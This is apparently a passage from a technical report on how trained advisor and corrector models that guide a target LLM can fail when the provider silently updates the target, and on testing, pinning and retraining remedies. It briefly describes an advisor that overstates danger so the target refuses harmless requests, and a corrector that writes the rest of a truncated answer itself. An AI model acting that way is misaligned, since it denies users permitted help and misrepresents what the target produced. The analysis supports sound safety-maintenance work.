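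A habit can also reverse from one version to the next. According to Anthropic's migration guide, Claude Opus 4.7 handed fewer tasks to subagents (helper models that work on part of a job) than Opus 4.6 did. Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models. An advisor trained with Opus 4.7 might have learned to encourage delegation, and it would then encourage Opus 5 to delegate more when that model already delegates too much on small tasks.

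Other instructions fail because the new model takes them literally. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 interprets prompts more literally than Opus 4.6 and doesn't extend an instruction from one item to the next unless told to. For code reviews, Anthropic advises against telling Opus 5 to "only report high-severity issues", because the model may obey and leave out real bugs.

Training can make an advisor especially vulnerable to a version change. Suppose the old target only partly follows strongly worded advice. Advice to "never discuss medication" then produces sensible caution and earns a high reward, so the advisor learns to give it. A more literal successor given the same advice refuses to explain how to give a dog its prescribed tablets. Prompt rewriters have a related weakness. BPO, the rewriter that Cheng and colleagues trained, sometimes dropped part of a request's context, and a more literal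 target will be less likely to infer what was left out.

A new version may also refuse what the advisor asks for. Opus 5 can refuse a prompt that tells it to write out its reasoning, verbatim or in a fixed format, and these refusals carry the label "reasoning_extraction". An advisor that has learned to ask for written reasoning could trigger this refusal on a harmless question. GPT-4's June 2023 version ignored the instruction to think step by step, so a target can also lose the benefit of such advice without refusing.

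Conflicts between instructions are a further problem. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than earlier models but is more sensitive to those in "skills", reusable instruction files that an application loads. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill may make the model pause and stop work early, so OpenAI suggests a prompt stating that the user's instructions take precedence over the skill's. This is sensible for a coding assistant. But if a safety advisor delivered its text through a skill file, the same rule would favour the user whenever the two disagreed, which is when the advisor is needed.

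### Changes in what a corrector receives

An update affects an ordinary corrector only through the target's answers. A safer version produces fewer bad answers to repair, and the form of the answers can change too. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 writes longer answers by default than earlier Opus models, and that Opus 4.7 is more direct than Opus 4.6 and uses fewer emoji. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra tends to use lists, tables and other formatting. A corrector trained on short, plain answers might damage a table while fixing a sentence in it.

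A version change can also cut answers short. Opus 5 reasons before answering unless the customer turns this off, whereas Opus 4.8 does so only on request. The customer's limit on output length covers both the reasoning and the answer, so a limit set for Opus 4.8 can end an Opus 5 answer partway through. A corrector would receive the fragment as though it were complete, and might write the rest itself.

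Broken formats matter most when another program has to read the output. Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models through the web interface. Responses to requests for JSON, a standard format for exchanging data, varied more between versions than responses to requests for database or login functions. Opus 4.5 wrapped the requested data in extra fields, and three other models returned empty JSON on security grounds where Haiku 3.5 had filled it in. These failures can happen, but the test had too few prompts and runs to estimate how often. If the field a corrector is meant to edit is nested inside another, the corrector may change nothing or rewrite the outer field.

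Some API changes would stop certain correctors from working at all. Lou and colleagues' Stream Aligner needs the target model to continue from a revised sentence. A customer using an API would normally do this by prefilling, which means supplying the opening of the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject prefilled answers with an error, so the customer would at least notice the failure.

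A corrector that edits an agent's thoughts could fail in a way that is harder to notice. Since Opus 4.7, the field that holds the model's reasoning is empty unless the customer asks for a summary, which Anthropic calls a silent change from Opus 4.6. A corrector reading that field would have nothing to correct. Asking the model to put its full reasoning in the visible answer instead could trigger the refusals described above.

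The target can even change from one request to the next. Opus 5 has classifiers that block some cybersecurity requests, and customers can choose to have another model, such as Opus 4.8, answer them instead. An advisor tuned to Opus 5 would then be guiding a different model on some of the most sensitive requests it handles.

### A length advisor after the bias has gone

In this invented example, a provider's improvement to the target model makes a good advisor harmful. The scores use Asawa and colleagues' reward for review length, which gives 1/1.3, or 0.77, to a review that misses the desired length by 30%.

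A user asks for 100 words. The target reliably writes 30% more than its prompt specifies, so without the advisor it writes 130 words and scores 0.77. During training, the advisor learns to specify 77% of the requested length because that gets the highest reward. Given "77 words", the target writes 100 and scores 1.0. The provider then fixes the bias without telling anyone.

| | Words alone | Score alone | Words with advisor | Score with advisor | Gain |
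|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 130 | 0.77 | 100 | 1.00 | +0.23 |
| After the update | 100 | 1.00 | 77 | 0.81 | −0.19 |

The target now follows the advice exactly, but the advice is wrong. A team that noticed the score fall from 1.00 to 0.81 might blame the provider for making the model worse. If the team then compared 0.81 with the unadvised score of 0.77 it measured before launch, it would wrongly conclude that the advisor still helped a little.

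An update that only partly fixes the target's excess can turn the advisor's gain into a loss. If the update cuts the excess from 30% to 20%, the advisor still adds about 0.10, but if it cuts the excess to 10%, the advisor subtracts 0.04. The advisor breaks even at an excess of about 13%.

The result also depends on the user stating the length. In Asawa and colleagues' experiment, only the advisor knew what each user preferred. If the target has to guess the length and writes 200 words, it scores 0.50 alone and 0.81 with the outdated advisor, a substantial gain. The advisor's knowledge of the user still helps, but its correction for the old bias now reduces the benefit.

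The same thing can happen with caution. An advisor trained with a target that complies too readily may learn to overstate the danger of a request, because doing so brings the target to about the right level of caution. If an update makes the target more cautious on its own, as happened to GPT-4 between March and June 2023, the advisor still overstates the danger and the target starts refusing harmless requests.

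### Reasons to expect an advisor to survive

The providers' guides also contain evidence to the contrary. Anthropic says that Opus 5 performs well on existing Opus 4.8 prompts, and its migration guide calls the model a "drop-in upgrade", though the guide also lists two changes that can break working code. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can follow longer instructions than its predecessors. Literal reading causes trouble when a prompt is carelessly worded, but it should also make a model more predictable. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 generally does better with carefully tuned prompts because it reads them literally.

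Ma and colleagues' results show that a plain instruction can keep working across model versions. On web comments, the prompt that described what counts as toxic beat the simple prompt on all five versions. It was the best of the four prompts on the first four versions, and lost that place only when the model changed from a chat version to one designed for completing text. On GitHub discussions, however, the same kind of description slightly lowered accuracy on the two oldest versions.

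Advisors have also kept working on announced successors, as Asawa and colleagues found with GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Those successors differ from the training targets far more than a typical silent update is likely to differ from the version before it, so an advisor that survives the larger change will often survive the smaller one. This doesn't always hold, because even a tiny update can fix the only fault the advisor was correcting, such as the length bias above.

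When an update makes the target better at following instructions, the target does more closely what the advice literally says. This helps if the advisor correctly writes that Matei wants ten words, but hurts if it asks for 77 words when the user wants 100. You can't tell from the advisor's score before the update which kind of advice it has learned to write.

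## Tests of ways to keep an advisor working

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep an advisor, or a tuned prompt, working when its target changes, but they have tested few of them by changing a trained advisor's target. The best evidence comes from adapting fixed prompts to a new model. Training on several targets, blocking updates that fail tests and turning the advisor off are still mostly proposals.

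### Training on several targets

An advisor trained with one target isn't penalised for advice that only that target can use. With several targets, it would earn the most reward for advice that works on all of them. Ji and colleagues' corrector and Cheng and colleagues' rewriter both learned from several models' answers, but their transfer results don't show how much the variety contributed. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which mixing models during training produced prompts that generalised better. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) leaves training an advisor with several targets to future work.

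Training an advisor on a mix of target models can't help if the models need opposite advice. In the earlier invented example, model 1 does best with checklists and model 2 with principles. Writing more checklists raises model 1's score by as much as it lowers model 2's, so their average is 0.7 for any mix of the two kinds of advice. Both models also score 0.7 without advice, so training on the pair gains nothing unless some other advice suits both. With an advisor that could tell them apart, one model would score 0.9 and the other 0.8.

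### Showing the advisor how the target behaves

An advisor could identify its target by reading the target's answers. Singhal and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to read ten of the target's answers, each marked right or wrong, and write a prompt that the target then uses for every question. If the target changes, the advisor can read ten answers from the new model and write a new prompt without retraining.

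The advisor was trained with gpt-oss-20b on a set of puzzles called Enigmata and then tried on five other models. The advisor wrote ten prompts for each model, and the table gives their average effect on accuracy compared with the ordinary prompt.

| Target | Average change in points |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (training target) | +16.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +12.3 |
| gpt-5-nano | +1.2 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | −1.7 |
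| gpt-5.4-nano | −2.7 |
| gemma-4-26b | −3.4 |

The advisor kept most of its gain on a larger model from the same family. On the other four models it did little good or slight harm, even though it had seen how each one answered. The best of the ten prompts did better, adding 8.5 points on gpt-5-nano and 2.8 on gemma-4-26b. Singhal and colleagues chose the best prompts by their test scores, which inflates these figures. Still, a team could generate several prompts, compare them and the original on separate problems, and keep the best one.

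The advisor can also revise an existing prompt after reading the target model's answers to it, which is close to the maintenance a team would need after an update. With the target it was trained on, revising another model's weak prompts raised scores on Enigmata by 9.6 points, but revising its own prompts added less than 3 points. Singhal and colleagues didn't test revision on a new target.

In the three-step design, Asawa and colleagues show the advisor the target's first attempt at the current request. If a stronger target has already solved the problem, the advisor can in principle leave the answer alone. The three-step design worked better than the two-step design on the tax task, but Asawa and colleagues give no scores for the comparison. The untrained advisor that lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on that task had also seen first attempts, so an advisor needs training to use them safely.

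### Penalising advice that does harm

Lingam and colleagues try to train the advisor not to give harmful advice. When advice lowers the target's score on a problem, ExecTune reduces the advisor's reward by a constant, κ, times the drop in score. On a pass-or-fail problem that the target fails alone, this penalty never applies because the score can't drop. On a problem that the target solves alone, advice that makes it fail reduces the reward by an extra κ. The difference in reward between success and failure on that problem grows from 1 to 1 + κ, so the advisor loses more reward by spoiling a good answer than by failing to repair a bad one.

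The main results compare whole training recipes, so they don't isolate the penalty. Before the stage that uses the penalty, the guide had already learned to imitate successful strategies and scored 81.1% on GSM8K, 76.7% on KodCode and 84.2% on HumanEval. The later stage raised these scores to 93.6%, 84.0% and 91.5%, but it also introduced rewards for correct answers, a valid format and a judge's rating, any of which could account for the improvement.

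The penalty also covers only answers that the training target gets right without the advisor. To protect a new target's correct answers, the team would have to measure the losses on that target and train again.

### Adapting old prompts to a new model

Wang and colleagues' method, PromptBridge, rewrites a prompt for a new model without training any weights. For each of a set of practice tasks, a search program finds a good prompt for the old model and another for the new model by running candidates, scoring the answers and having a language model suggest revisions. GPT-5 then compares the pairs and summarises how prompts for the two models differ. It uses that summary to rewrite prompts for other tasks.

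Wang and colleagues tested this on prompts written for GPT-4o. The table shows average accuracy over five sets of programming problems. The general optimiser is an OpenAI tool that improves prompts without using the practice pairs.

| New model | Old prompt unchanged | General optimiser | PromptBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.5% | 62.7% | 69.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.1% | 67.8% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.2% | 40.6% | 42.6% |

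PromptBridge improved on the unchanged prompt in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. It also came close to matching the prompts that Wang and colleagues tuned directly for o3 and o4-mini, which averaged 69.8% and 68.0%. The summary seems to matter, at least for Llama. When GPT-5 received five example pairs instead of the summary, Llama averaged 36.2%, slightly worse than with the unchanged prompt.

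The method helped less in a system of four cooperating agents. When Wang and colleagues replaced the model behind only one agent, the adapted prompt did worse than the old one in four of six cases, though the differences were mostly small. An advisor and its target are also models working together, so adapting the text between them may not help.

These experiments also did not include a trained advice model, which writes new text for every request. A team could have GPT-5 rewrite each piece of advice, which would add a model call per request, or adapt only the advisor's own instructions, but neither approach has been tested. Venkataraman and colleagues report that fixed prompts translated by their automated method matched expert-written ones with 97% less manual iteration, but this result is for data extraction, not safety.

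*Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024) suggests adapting a prompt to a new model version by using examples that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, which Echterhoff and colleagues call negative flips. This focuses the work on what the update broke, but it requires the old version's answers, which a team will have after a silent change only if it saved them.

### What retraining costs

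The most direct remedy is to train a new advisor with the new target, but this is expensive. Asawa and colleagues estimate that training takes 32,000 target calls, or thousands of dollars with a frontier model. In the three-step design, a team can avoid doubling the number of calls by collecting the first attempts once and reusing them in every pass. A well-chosen starting prompt may reduce the cost further. On the review-length task, an advisor whose instructions mentioned length reached a reward of 0.941 in 5 passes, while one with vaguer instructions needed 20.

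Singhal and colleagues' method needs more calls because it tries each prompt on ten questions. Their training run produced 12,800 prompts, which comes to about 128,000 calls to the target model at one answer per question. They kept this affordable by training with a small open model. A team could save money the same way, but the advisor would then again have to transfer to the model the team uses.

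None of these estimates covers continuing to train an old advisor with a new target. Continued training might take far fewer calls than starting again, particularly after a small update, but it would also have to undo behavior that suited the old version.

### Pinning a snapshot

Pinning the target model, by naming a snapshot in every request, avoids the problem while the provider keeps that snapshot available and unchanged. No experiment has measured how well this preserves an advisor's gain. The evidence is indirect. For example, log-probability monitoring detected no change in one GPT-4o snapshot between June and December 2025. Pinning can't prevent changes to safety classifiers or other software around the model, and the team still has to switch to another model or snapshot when the provider retires the pinned one.

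OpenAI and Anthropic offer fixed version names through their APIs, although Chishti and colleagues say that providers rarely expose version identifiers. The lack of identifiers was a problem in their own tests, which used Claude's web interface. Pinning a version also gives the team time to run the old and new versions side by side and to save the old one's answers, with and without the advisor, before the provider retires it.

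### Testing before each switch

Chishti and colleagues propose that customers manage model updates much as they manage other software updates. A team first writes a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements. It then groups its tests by the kind of damage a failure would do, so that a good average can't hide a serious failure in one group. A compatibility gate compares each group's results with the contract and blocks the update for review if any group doesn't meet it.

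In their example, a coding assistant's database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, all its structured output must have the right format, and there must be no security violations. If the new version fails, the team can adapt its prompts, change the workflow or use a fallback model, and then test again.

In an exploratory evaluation, Chishti and colleagues ran their 25 prompts by hand and found formatting failures that an overall score could have hidden. They didn't measure how often a gate would block a harmless update or let a harmful one through, and they say they chose their thresholds by intuition.

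Thresholds like these are hard to check with few tests. If a model passes exactly 95% of requests in the long run, it will miss a 95% threshold about half the time. Finding no violations in 25 independent tests is still compatible with a true violation rate of about 11%, and finding none in 100 is compatible with a rate of about 3%.

A gate also works only for changes that the customer can postpone. By the time a team detects a silent change, its users are already receiving the new behaviour. Running the same tests on a schedule is still useful, but a failed test can then only prompt a repair or a move to another model.

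### Measuring how many outcomes changed

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple drift statistic for such tests. They sort each response into an outcome type, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. The statistic is the share of test requests whose outcome changes between versions:

D = Pr[outcome under the old version ≠ outcome under the new version]

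Suppose a new version answers 4 out of 100 requests that the old one refused, and refuses 4 others that the old one answered. The refusal rate is unchanged, but D is 8%, and the team can inspect those eight requests. Some of the changes may be improvements.

Abbas and colleagues point out that D doesn't detect a change in an answer's content if its type stays the same. If the old version gives the correct tablet dose for a dog and the new version gives a dangerous one, both count as answers and D doesn't change. They recommend scoring correctness as well. Their paper is conceptual, and they don't test the statistic on a deployed system.

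Random variation can also raise D even when the model hasn't been updated. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, two independent runs will disagree on it 18% of the time. Running the old version twice gives a baseline, as in the null test that Kaplan recommends.

### Running the target with and without the advisor

If the team tests only advised answers, neither D nor a correctness score shows whether the advisor still helps. In this invented example, a target scores 80% alone and 90% with the advisor before three different updates.

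| Situation | With advisor | Without advisor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 90% | 80% | +10 |
| The target gets worse at the task | 85% | 75% | +10 |
| The target makes less use of the advice | 85% | 80% | +5 |
| The target improves on its own | 90% | 88% | +2 |

A team that looked only at the advised scores would see the same fall in the second and third rows and no change in the fourth, though each case calls for a different response. If the target has got worse but the advisor adds as much as before, the team may want a different target. If the target makes less use of the advice, adapting or retraining the advisor could help. If the target has improved on its own, the advisor may no longer be worth using.

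Testing the model only without the advisor would be just as misleading, because the unadvised score is 80% both before the update and in the third row, where the advisor's gain has halved. The team needs to test both versions with and without the advisor, using the same requests and scoring rule.

### How many requests a test needs

Small test sets can't reliably detect a loss of a few points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, the approximate number of requests per version is

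n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15] / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

The constant 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The requests have to be independent. Running 25 prompts 27 times each gives 675 answers, but they mostly show how the model handles those 25 prompts. With one answer to each of 25 prompts per version, the score would have to fall from 90% to about 58% for the test to have the same 80% chance of detecting the drop.

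Giving both versions the same requests can reduce the number of requests needed. If 10% of requests go from right to wrong and 5% go from wrong to right, accuracy again falls by 5 points, but about 470 requests are enough.

Detecting a change in the gain takes more requests, because all four scores contain random error. For the fall from +10 to +5 in the table above, a team using separate requests for each score would need about 1,700 per score, or roughly 6,800 target calls in total. That is about a fifth of the 32,000 calls that Asawa and colleagues estimate for retraining. Using the same requests for all four scores would usually reduce the number of calls needed here too.

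Detecting rare failures also takes large samples. For example, detecting a rise in dangerous answers from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 requests per version. A team can use fewer requests by testing mostly on those likely to cause such failures, but the failure rate it measures will not be the rate among ordinary users.

### Turning the advisor off

If the advisor no longer helps, a team can send requests straight to the target, which immediately removes any harm from the advisor and saves the cost of running it. A team could instead let the target decide when to ask for advice, but the frontier models that Asawa and colleagues tried rarely asked, so a useful advisor could go almost unused.

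Abbas and colleagues propose a framework that could help decide whether to keep an advisor on, though they didn't write it for advisors or test it. They value a system by what its correct answers are worth minus what it costs to run, including retries, human review and ordinary failures. If an advisor makes 2 more answers in every 100 correct and each is worth a dollar, it adds 2 cents per request, so it should be turned off if it costs 3 cents per request.

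One approach limits how often each severe harm may occur, instead of weighing those harms against benefits. Under that rule, a safety advisor could be worth keeping even if it makes the average answer slightly worse, provided that the system would exceed the limit without it. An advisor that improves the average answer but pushes severe failures over the limit would have to be removed.

The team also has to decide what to do when a test is inconclusive. A test with only a few dozen requests will often show no statistically significant gain, even if the advisor is useful. Turning off a writing advisor on that evidence risks somewhat worse prose, but turning off a safety advisor could let through dangerous answers that the test was too small to reveal.
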